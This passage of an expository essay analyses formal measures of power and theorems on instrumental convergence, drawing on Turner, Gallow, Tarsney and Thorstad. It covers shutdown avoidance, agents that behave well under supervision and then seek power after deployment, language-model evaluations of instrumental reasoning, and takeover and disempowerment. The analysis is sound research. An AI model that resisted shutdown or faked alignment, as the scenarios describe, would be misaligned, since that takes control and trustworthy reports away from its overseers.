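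A numerical measure must still give each department a score. An *event* in the table below is any set of outcomes, such as "Lima or Oslo".

| Measure | E | F | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all lotteries that the option set covers | 25% | 16% | E |
| Average best utility, with independent uniform utilities | 0.625 | 0.600 | E |
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits | 0.214 bits | E |
| Average best probability over all events | 0.688 | 0.650 | E |
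| Capability measure, exponent 2, single cities as goals | −0.42 bits | 0.11 bits | F |
| Capability measure, exponent 2, all events as goals | 2.25 bits | 2.00 bits | E |

For the second row, the highest, middle and lowest of three uniform draws average ¾, ½ and ¼. Rosa's average is therefore (¾ + ½)/2 = 0.625 in E and (3 × ¾ + ½ + ¼)/5 = 0.6 in F. For empowerment, the best strategy is to choose each of her three options equally often. This makes the cities equally likely, with an entropy of 1.585 bits. Once an observer knows her choice, the remaining uncertainty about the city is 1 bit in E and 1.371 bits in F.

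Tarsney mentions the average over all events as a measure that fits the ordinary idea of power fairly well. Rosa can get any particular city with probability ½ in E and 3/5 in F, and any particular pair with probability 1 in E and 4/5 in F. The full set of three cities always has probability 1 and the empty set has probability 0, so the average over all eight events is 5.5/8 in E and 5.2/8 in F.

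The last two rows use Heitzig and Potham's measure, taking Rosa's capability for a goal to be her best chance of attaining it. When only single cities count as goals, the squares of these chances add up to 0.75 in E and 1.08 in F. If pairs and the full set also count, the sums are 4.75 in E and 4 in F, so adding broader goals reverses the ranking.

E scores higher in five of the six rows, but this gives little reason to predict that Rosa will join it. If only one city would satisfy her, she will join F. When an analyst lists only single cities as goals, the list covers only people who would accept just one city. Adding pairs brings in people who would be happy with either of two cities, and they prefer E. The list of possible goals therefore acts partly as a prior, even if the analyst never mentions one.

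### Agents that are easy or hard to please

E suits agents Tarsney calls *easy to please*, who find most outcomes nearly as good as possible and mainly want to prevent a few bad ones. F suits agents Tarsney calls *hard to please*, who find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible and mainly want to promote a few good ones.

Knowing the average value that agents place on outcomes would not settle every case, because the spread of their values matters too. Suppose there are four cities. Department G lets Rosa pick two and tosses a coin to choose between them. Department H gives her favourite a 70% chance, excludes her last choice, and gives the other two 15% each.

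| Values of the four cities | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The cities are worth 0.5 on average in both rows. In the first row, Rosa mainly wants to end up in the better half, and G guarantees that. In the second row, the two middle cities are equally good, and she mainly wants to get the best city and avoid the worst.

### Accepting a partial ranking

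One response is to rank two situations only when their order is the same under every prior that meets the ignorance conditions. This can rank some pairs that the four inclusion relations leave unranked. With three outcomes, an observer can count how many of the six ways of assigning the values 1, m and 0 favour each situation, and repeat the count for every possible m. If one situation's count is never lower than the other's, random agents are at least as likely to choose it under every such prior.

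Carol's decision between resigning and staying passes this test, because resigning never does worse than staying in the count. Rosa's decision fails, because all six assignments favour F when m is below 1/3 and all six favour E when m is above 1/3.

The drawback of a partial ranking is that it gives no forecast in cases like Rosa's, and Tarsney expects most real choices to involve trade-offs of some kind. An observer who gives Rosa a 50% chance of joining E is in effect assuming that m is as likely to be above 1/3 as below it. An observer who wants to avoid such assumptions has to leave the probability open.

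### Completing the ranking with a prior

The other response is to adopt one prior and calculate the probabilities. If the values of the three cities are independent uniform draws, the middle value is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two. It is therefore more than a third of the way up, and Rosa joins E, with probability 2/3. With independent draws from a normal distribution, which Gallow uses for some results, the probability is about 68%.

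In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of, and asked objectors which one he should use instead. This is a fair demand of someone who claims that most agents will seek power, since "most" is only meaningful given some way of weighing possible goals. But the lack of a better proposal doesn't show that his distribution is accurate.

Gallow's assumptions already imply the disputed point. They treat values above and below the average alike, so any set of values is as likely as its mirror image, in which good and bad change places. This makes m as likely to be below 1/3 as above 2/3, so Rosa joins E at least half the time. This amounts to assuming that agents are as likely to be easy to please as hard to please, which an ignorant observer has no evidence for. That assumption also wouldn't settle the choice between G and H, because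 each of the two sets of values in that case is its own mirror image.

Suppose instead that each city's value is the cube of a uniform draw, so that half of all outcomes are worth less than 1/8. This prior also meets the ignorance conditions, but now Rosa joins F with a probability of about 57%. Her average best utility is exactly 0.35 in both departments, so a ranking by average success ties them even though she is more likely to choose F. The average reflects how much agents gain or lose as well as how many of them gain.

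With some priors, no ranking predicts the more likely choice in every pair. Suppose m is equally likely to be close to 0, ½ or 1, and Rosa is considering three other departments. Each offers fixed probabilities, which she can assign to the cities as she likes. Q offers 60%, 30% and 10%, R offers 54%, 40% and 6%, and P offers a choice between two sets, either 64%, 18% and 18% or 46%, 46% and 8%.

| Value of second choice | P | Q | R |
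|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| ½ | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Suppose an agent would choose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P, each two times in three. Any ranking of the three options misorders at least one pair. For example, P has the highest average success, but the agent is more likely to choose R when only P and R are available. A forecaster with a prior should therefore calculate the probability of each choice directly and treat average success as a shortcut that can fail.

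### What could justify a prior

To predict Rosa's choice between E and F, an observer only needs to know how likely m is to exceed 1/3. The observer can estimate this by asking similar employees whether they would prefer their second-choice city for certain, or a one-in-three chance of their favourite and a two-in-three chance of their last choice. Those who prefer the certain city have an m above 1/3. If 70 out of 100 employees prefer it, the observer can put the chance that Rosa joins E at about 70%, without settling the rest of the prior.

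This kind of evidence is useful only if Rosa's goals formed in much the same way as those of the people in the sample. For artificial agents, Thorstad argues that the observer needs assumptions about how well the agent learns and what environment it was trained in, and that Turner and colleagues' model represents neither. Gallow ends by calling for more careful empirical work. Knowing the designers' reward function is not enough, because trained agents need not come close to maximising reward, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

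The observer also needs to know what the agent believes about its options. Levinstein and Rushing make this point about forecasting in general. If Rosa wrongly thinks that department F grants 90% of requests, and that the other two cities share the remaining 10% equally, she will join it unless her second choice is worth more than 8/9.

Evidence about goals may also undermine the symmetry between outcomes. Thorstad imagines being able to help an old lady across the street or rob her, and valuing these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make robbery the better choice. If blackmail and murder are also possible, three quarters of the ways to reassign the four values give a crime the highest value. Thorstad replies that adding more crimes to the list barely makes someone more likely to want to commit one. Similarly, a record of what Rosa's colleagues chose might show that nearly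 all of them prefer Lima. The permuted relations would then no longer be justified, because they treat the cities as interchangeable. Plain inclusion would be unaffected, because it doesn't rely on symmetry.

The prior that Heitzig and Potham would allow in their measure could also change with such evidence. A machine could start out ignorant of a person's goals and gradually learn about them. How fast it learned and forgot would determine whether it acted more like an assistant serving the person's current goals or more like a machine that keeps many options open for them. The prior used to calculate average success could change in the same way. If an observer learned exactly what Rosa wanted, that prior would include only one utility function, and her average success would be the highest expected utility she can attain, which is the simplest goal-relative measure of power.

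## Whether agents with unknown goals choose more power

Agents may tend to choose more power in the cases that a measure ranks, even if it doesn't rank every case. The best-known theorems to this effect come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The paper uses the same Markov decision processes as POWER and counts how many ways of reassigning rewards to states make a given action optimal.

### Why most goals count against shutdown

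Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or settle permanently in one of nine rooms. Its reward depends only on where it is, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. For any ten different rewards, shutdown gets the highest one in a tenth of the ways to assign them to shutdown and the nine rooms. In the rest, the robot does best by staying on and going to a room.

Turner and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. The first holds at any discount rate. Suppose an agent can go left into one region or right into another, and can't enter either region in any other way. If the paths on the right include a relabelled copy of the paths on the left, then for any reward function, going right is optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as going left.

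The second result concerns patterns that an agent can keep up forever, such as staying in one room or alternating between two. If one set of patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set. They therefore tend not to settle in any given state. A robot can pass through a room without settling there, but it can't leave permanent shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

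Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man position in which going left gets the player killed by a ghost, while the other directions leave thousands of lasting patterns of play within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and behaves optimally. Irregular chance events can also prevent one region from containing an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

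The theorems also count goals without weighting them by how much is at stake for each. Suppose staying on carries a penalty, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the values of places. The table gives the probability that the robot stays on under three symmetric priors.

| The observer's prior | No cost | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten places is worth nearly 1, the rest nearly 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
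| Values are independent uniform draws | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Nine of the ten places are worth nearly 1, the other nearly 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The first column is the same throughout because some room is nearly always at least slightly better than shutdown. In the last row, though, the difference is usually too small to justify what the robot would have to give up. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's goals can't tell which row applies.

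### A detour for the sake of power

Agents don't always choose more POWER, even when one position clearly offers more of it. Suppose Sam is looking for somewhere to live. One road leads to a cabin, and another leads to a junction from which he can reach either of two villages. He can also reach the junction through the cabin, but that takes a day longer. He can settle in the cabin or in either village. The values of all these places are independent uniform draws, and Sam is extremely patient.

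From the cabin he can have the best of three places, which is worth 3/4 on average. From the junction he can have the better of two, which is worth 2/3, so the cabin has more POWER. But he should go to the cabin first only if it is his favourite place, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise, the direct road gets him to his favourite village a day sooner. An example in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has the same four numbers and shows that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

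This happens because POWER is a mean. When the cabin is Sam's favourite, going there improves each later day by 1/4 on average, which is the average gap between the highest and the middle of three draws. The cabin is his favourite a third of the time, so the mean improvement is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. In the other two thirds of cases, he loses part of the value of one day by taking the detour, which hardly matters over a long life. The less frequent large gains therefore outweigh the small losses in the mean. But the probability that an action is optimal depends, like a median, on how many goals the action is best for, and the direct road is best for most of Sam's possible goals.

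The theorems apply at a fork where each branch permanently rules out the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The theorems don't apply to Sam's choice because both roads lead to the villages.

### When power is nearly absolute

The prediction that an agent will choose more power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining enormous power. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better situation, and all would gain from it except those that can already guarantee a favourite outcome. Absolute power is probably impossible, but expected utility changes continuously with an agent's options, so an agent would value nearly absolute power almost as much.

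Suppose an agent has an expected utility of 0.5 if it leaves things as they are. If it tries to gain absolute power, success is worth 1 to it, and failure brings about its worst outcome, worth 0. It should try if its chance of success is above 50%. Now suppose it has many strong rivals, so that even if it wins, it gains only enough influence to raise its expected utility to 0.6. It should try only if its chance of success is above 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Tarsney adds that seeking power in such a world typically rules out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet, private life.

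An agent that already expects a utility of 0.95 would need better than a 95% chance of success to risk seeking even absolute power. Easily satisfied agents are often in this position, so the forecast still depends partly on goals that the observer doesn't know. Tarsney accepts this limit, and says the most interesting probability would be the probability that an agent seeks power when success is unlikely and failure would be bad for it. But he points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent tends to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

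### What random desires favour

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar model, in which an agent called Sia has randomly sampled desires. When Sia has more than two options, or has to choose again later, he finds that she is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement.

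The bias against chance appears when there are at least three options. Suppose one leads to a certain outcome, another to a coin toss between two other outcomes, and a third to equal chances of four more. The values of all seven outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. An observer expects the same value from each option, but the certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad, because mixing several outcomes averages out their values. In general, the standard deviation of an option's expected utility is proportional to

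√(Σ p²),

where p runs over the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for the certain outcome, 0.71 for the coin toss and 0.5 for the four equal chances. The certain outcome is the best of the three options with a probability of 38%, compared with 33% and 29% for the others. It is also the most likely to be the worst.

Gallow doubts that this bias favours power. Sia may not be able to predict what she would choose after improving her own mind, so cognitive enhancement could leave more to chance. A future without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they responded. He also proves that in a one-off decision with n options, the probability that Sia chooses any given option is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, provided outcomes include which option she chose. With three options, each has a probability of at least 25%, so none can exceed 50%.

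A simple example explains the bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. She gets whichever of two outcomes she now prefers if she keeps her desires, and A with changed desires if she doesn't. If her present values for these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and accepts that it may make Sia less willing to let people shut her down to change what she wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals at all. Gallow's claim is weaker, since it concerns only how often a random agent would do better by keeping its goals.

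The bias towards later choices is closest to power as a range of outcomes. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best, so she waits with a probability of 4/5. Gallow replies that wanting the chance of further choices isn't the same as wanting to protect them. He imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again.

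If she can play at most two rounds, there are five outcomes: stopping at once, dying in the first round, stopping after the first round, dying in the second, and surviving both. If the values she assigns to these outcomes are independent normal draws, she is about 64% likely to play at least once. So the number of later choices can matter more to a random agent than whether it survives to make them.

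This example depends on treating survival after no rounds, one round and two rounds as three unrelated outcomes. It also leaves out what Sia could do with the rest of her life. Suppose that survival let her choose freely among ten further outcomes, the same ten whenever she stopped playing, and that she did not care in which round she died. She would then play only if death were better than all ten, which has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Tarsney's argument for survival is that living agents can do more than dead ones, but survival counts for little in Gallow's game because it gives Sia nothing further to do.

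Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to choose either. Similarly, the biases he describes could make Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without making extermination probable. This is a good reply to anyone who treats convergence as nearly certain, but it is less reassuring for someone who thinks that even a modest probability of disaster is too high.

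### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and that the argument for existential risk depends on the third.

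An agent may not pursue power that would be useful to it, largely because acquiring power can have drawbacks. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Better technology would help her with many errands, but developing it would delay this one. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

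Tarsney's framework partly avoids this objection. Its outcomes can include delay, effort and anything else the agent cares about, so choosing between decision trees already means choosing what to pursue. But when outcomes include these things, the more powerful position rarely offers everything the other one does, and the strongest theorems no longer apply.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. One possible account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but then we need to know what to compare the action with. In the formal models, each action is compared with the other options the agent has.

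Thorstad's last step concerns how far an agent would go to gain power. A theorem about which of two positions the agent prefers can't show this. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are otherwise more sympathetic to convergence arguments, accept a similar point. A state may seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

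Thorstad's Dreamland example has a vast number of nearly identical states. Supporters of the theorems can discount these states by counting only options that differ in ways the agent cares about, but then they need to know something about the agent's goals. The theorems also directly concern shutdown, and Thorstad points out that an agent can resist shutdown without seeking control over anyone.

### Where real agents get their goals

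The theorems describe what happens when rewards are reassigned among states, but real agents don't get their goals that way. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and seven other states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so it prefers to shut down. Only one in eight reassignments gives the 3 to shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. The reassignments would matter if slightly different training could easily have produced them. Thorstad doubts that it could for agents that are good at learning values and have reasonably well-chosen training.

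*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they can show at most that designers need to exercise some judgement. It also objects that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning to model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, which may be too crude to represent how the agent would respond to moral reasons. Even if the agent understood those reasons, it would also have to care about them to act on them.

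One reply extends the theorems to agents that don't find optimal plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. It argues that these procedures tend to seek power when they are *retargetable*, roughly meaning that changing their settings can redirect them towards other outcomes. Suppose that 70% of the time a robot goes to the place its designer chose, and otherwise it goes to one of the ten places at random. If the designer is equally likely to choose any of the ten, the robot still ends up somewhere other than shutdown 90% of the time. The extension answers the objection that real agents make mistakes, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, since designers don't choose targets at random.

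Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to answering Thorstad. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its rewards in training. They prove that when this agent faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation, it is likely to avoid shutdown, because training limits its goals for familiar states but leaves its goals for unfamiliar ones open. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies the crucial assumption, which is roughly that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training.

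The robot with nine rooms shows how much the probability of avoiding shutdown depends on this assumption. If the robot has never encountered shutdown or any of the rooms in training, and their values are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, it avoids shutdown with a probability of 90%. If training has taught it to value shutdown at 0.9, it avoids shutdown only if some room is worth more than that, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Training that also taught the robot how to value new rooms could lower the probability much further.

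Agents may also generalise in predictable ways. Thorstad mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and went on to collect keys for their own sake. The designers did not want this goal, but it was closely connected with past rewards. An observer who knew about this connection could predict the agent's behaviour better than one who treated all goals compatible with its training as equally likely.

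*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Krakovna and Kramar's result is a proof, not an experiment, and that it replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with another idealisation. It also cites Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, who warns that trained agents do not optimise reward. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it weakens the inference from it to the systems developers actually train.

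*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a way training could favour the worrying goals. An agent with goals its designers didn't intend may behave well because it predicts that supervisors would penalise anything else. The high rewards it earns then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. After deployment, it may seek power more openly. If this happens, assuming symmetry between goals would understate the danger. But the mechanism requires an agent that already has such goals and can predict its supervisors' reactions, so it doesn't explain where the goals came from.

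Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the convergence argument depends on power being useful, not on AI systems resembling people. This is his reply to sceptics, who sometimes say that people seek power because evolution selected for it and that AI systems have no such history. He takes more seriously the related objection that developers may find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power, because they can try to do so, whereas no such effort shaped human evolution.

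An agent trained in this way might dislike seeking power even when power would help it. Tarsney accepts that this possibility rules out predicting with certainty that agents will seek power. He argues that an ignorant observer should still consider an aversion to seeking power no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents may choose more power on balance. Suppose power would bring an agent a gain of 0.1, and its attitude to seeking power adds an amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With this variation in attitude, the probability that the agent seeks power falls from 100% to 55%. If developers deliberately train for aversion, the two attitudes are no longer equally likely, and the prediction could reverse.

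### Tests on language models

Experiments could show which goals training produces, but the available results are less direct. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether further training made a language model express more of the reasoning that convergence arguments predict. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental reasoning.

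The researchers gave the same tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released model, from successive stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to mathematical or coding problems.

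| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The overall fall is probably not due to chance. Between the first and the final version, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and only 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A larger model with 32 billion parameters showed a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Some prompts described the behaviour in more harmful terms than others, but Alparslan and colleagues found that adjusting for this left the fall unchanged.

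The peak at step 200 is much less certain. The shares at the nearest tested steps on either side were 34.2% and 38.2%, and most of the rise from 25% had happened before RLVR began. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak. Two judges who each labelled 46% of answers as instrumental at random would agree about half the time. Agreement was 88% for the final version, but two judges who each labelled 12% of answers as instrumental at random would agree about 79% of the time.

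These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes instrumental reasoning more common. They don't refute the theorems, because a model that gains nothing from staying on after it answers a maths problem has no instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have narrowed the model's behaviour to patterns of reasoning that the checking program rewards. They also stress that a high score shows only that instrumental reasoning appeared in an answer, not that the model had a matching goal or would act on it elsewhere. Likewise, a low score doesn't show that the model lacked such a goal.

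*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines *effective empowerment* as the average information that an agent's actions carry into later states when it behaves as it normally does. If rewards are uniformly distributed, higher empowerment should go with higher expected reward, so the measure may indicate an agent's capability without reference to a particular task.

Because the measure reflects the agent's usual behaviour, an agent that could take control but holds back would score low. A high score doesn't show that an agent seeks influence, because it may simply be good at its task. To test for influence-seeking, researchers would have to check whether the agent moves to positions with more influence when its task doesn't require it.

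### An experiment that could decide

In a better test, researchers would train agents on a variety of ordinary tasks and then put them in an unfamiliar environment with two branches. One branch would lead to a single lasting outcome, such as shutdown, and the other to a free choice among three others. If the agents' goals were symmetric between the four outcomes, about 75% of agents would take the second branch. The goals would need to come from ordinary training, because training each agent on a different permutation of rewards would make this result almost inevitable for competent agents and so wouldn't settle the dispute.

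In some of the environments, the additional outcomes should be harmful to people. Thorstad would expect well-trained agents to avoid the larger branch there, while a forecaster who assumed symmetric goals would still expect 75% of them to take it. In other environments, the additional outcomes should all be alike, as in Dreamland. Agents that still preferred the larger branch there would be attracted to having more options for its own sake.

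The researchers should also attach a gradually increasing penalty to the larger branch. Suppose 75% of agents took it when there was no penalty, but only 10% did when the penalty was a hundredth of what was at stake. Then the theorems would correctly predict which branch most agents prefer, but Gallow and Thorstad would be right that few agents pursue it. If most agents still took the larger branch when the penalty reached half of what was at stake, a branch's usefulness would be a good guide to whether agents pursue it, at least for agents trained in that way.

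## Whether a wide range of outcomes means power over people

An agent can have many options without controlling anybody. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering a pizza. Everyone prefers mushrooms and green peppers, but they are all so meek that they would go along with anyone who suggested different toppings. Each person can therefore bring about any possible pizza with certainty, which means that everyone has absolute power even though nobody has taken power from anyone else.

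This works only because the others would give way. If two people insist on different toppings, at most one can get what they want. Tarsney suggests that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since one can then get what they want only if the other can't prevent it. An agent seeking power in that situation will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for this to future work, but a small example shows what they depend on.

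### Four plots of land

Suppose Nina and Omar each own two of four plots and choose whether to grow wheat or barley on each plot they own, so each person has four options, or 2 bits. If Nina takes over one of Omar's plots, she has eight options (3 bits) and he has two (1 bit). As long as the crops on the other plots stay the same, her new option set includes her old one and his old one includes his new one, so by inclusion she has gained power and he has lost it.

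Nina and Omar can also both gain options. If Nina leaves Omar's land alone, finds a variety of oats that grows on all four plots and shares the seed, each of them has nine options, or about 3.2 bits.

A person's number of options can rise even when he loses control over something. Suppose Nina takes one of Omar's plots but gives him seed for three new crops. He can now grow any of five crops on his remaining plot, so he has five options instead of four. But he no longer decides what grows on the plot he lost, so his new position doesn't rank above his old one by inclusion.

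How much Omar minds losing a plot depends on how his goals relate to Nina's. Suppose there are again two crops, and Omar and Nina each have a favourite crop for each plot and care equally about all four plots. The table shows the average share of plots that grow each person's favourite.

| Their goals | Two plots each: Nina, Omar | Nina has three: Nina, Omar |
|---|---|---|
| always the same | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
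| unrelated | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.875, 0.625 |
| always opposed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

If their goals are the same, Omar loses nothing that he cares about. If their goals are unrelated, Nina's choice suits him half the time, so he loses half as much as he would if their goals were opposed. Nina therefore has a reason to take Omar's land even if she bears him no ill will, because they sometimes disagree about a plot that only one of them can control.

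### Power in games

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER to situations like this. (These are the online names of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, the lead author of the original theorems.) They define a player's POWER as the best expected reward the player could get if the others kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. They then consider *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. They prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing their own strategy alone.

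Suppose Nina and Omar each show one side of a coin. Nina gets a point if the sides match and Omar gets one if they don't, so c is 1.

| Nina shows heads | Omar shows heads | Nina's POWER | Omar's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, both players are predictable, so each could win every round if the other didn't change. Nina becomes less predictable between the second row and the third. This lowers Omar's POWER because he can no longer exploit her habit, but it doesn't raise her own. Stavrianos and Turner conclude that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

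One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it odd that total power should be greatest when everyone plays badly. This result and the pizza example are both odd because each person's power is calculated with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, so they can't all use it at once. Turner had first considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. Under that definition, both players would have ½ in every row, and nobody at the pizza table could count on the others giving way.

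The theorem assumes direct opposition, so it doesn't show that agents with merely different goals must compete. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, describes a range from constant-sum games to games where all players receive the same reward. Power isn't scarce in the relevant sense when all players receive the same reward.

### Agents that seek empowerment

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, did something similar for empowerment. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and other agents' actions as noise. In the simplest case, an agent's empowerment is

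½ × log₂ (1 + signal ÷ noise).

With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, this is 2 bits. If a neighbour's movements raise the noise to 5, the value falls to 1 bit. The method adjusts each agent's mix of actions in response to the noise from the others, and repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the first simulation, an elastic cord joined two pendulums at their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured how much it could influence its own angle. When both agents tried to maximise their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the cord held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. When one agent instead tried to maximise the other's empowerment, the other needed less strength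 to get upright.

The stronger agent dominated its neighbour because it was trying to control its own angle and the cord connected the two agents, even though it had no goal of controlling the neighbour. But these agents were built to seek empowerment, so the simulation doesn't show that agents with other goals would seek it.

There were also results other than dominance. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of turning to match one's neighbours made the whole flock line up, and average empowerment fell. When each agent also tried to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 tried to maximise the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest, who lined up with one another. Shah and colleagues describe the others as sacrificing their own freedom of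 direction. Machines built to empower one particular person could restrict other people in a similar way.

### Control over what people need

Levinstein and Rushing use a separate term, *resource control power*, for the kind of power that worries people most. It is the ability to hand out, withhold or otherwise control resources that matter to humanity, including what other people do. Someone who controlled one of Jupiter's moons might be able to bring about a vast number of outcomes, but they would not decide humanity's fate the way someone who controlled all the iron on Earth would.

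The main example is the president of the United States. Nobody else can move money, goods and people so easily, so in this sense the president is the most powerful person in the world. But the office makes some goals harder to achieve, such as the baseball career mentioned earlier, so neither the president's option set nor a private citizen's contains all of the other. A numerical measure could rank either person higher, depending on which outcomes it counts.

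An agent that seeks more options may therefore have no interest in controlling people. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI system without a body might want people around to trade with, or might find simpler ways to reach its goals than taking over. It might take over if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, a personal estimate that none of the formal measures implies. Thorstad would add that even agents that pursue power may stop well short of catastrophe.

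### Three ways for people to lose power

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that losing power to AI could mean:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning they can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives, for example to get food and shelter or form social connections.
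- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales points out a gap in the simplest argument for expecting any of these. Domination requires someone to be dominated, but the claim that power is useful for most goals is about the power *to* do things, which one agent can gain without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may get rich while also giving patients more options. So people don't necessarily become less powerful when AI systems become more powerful.

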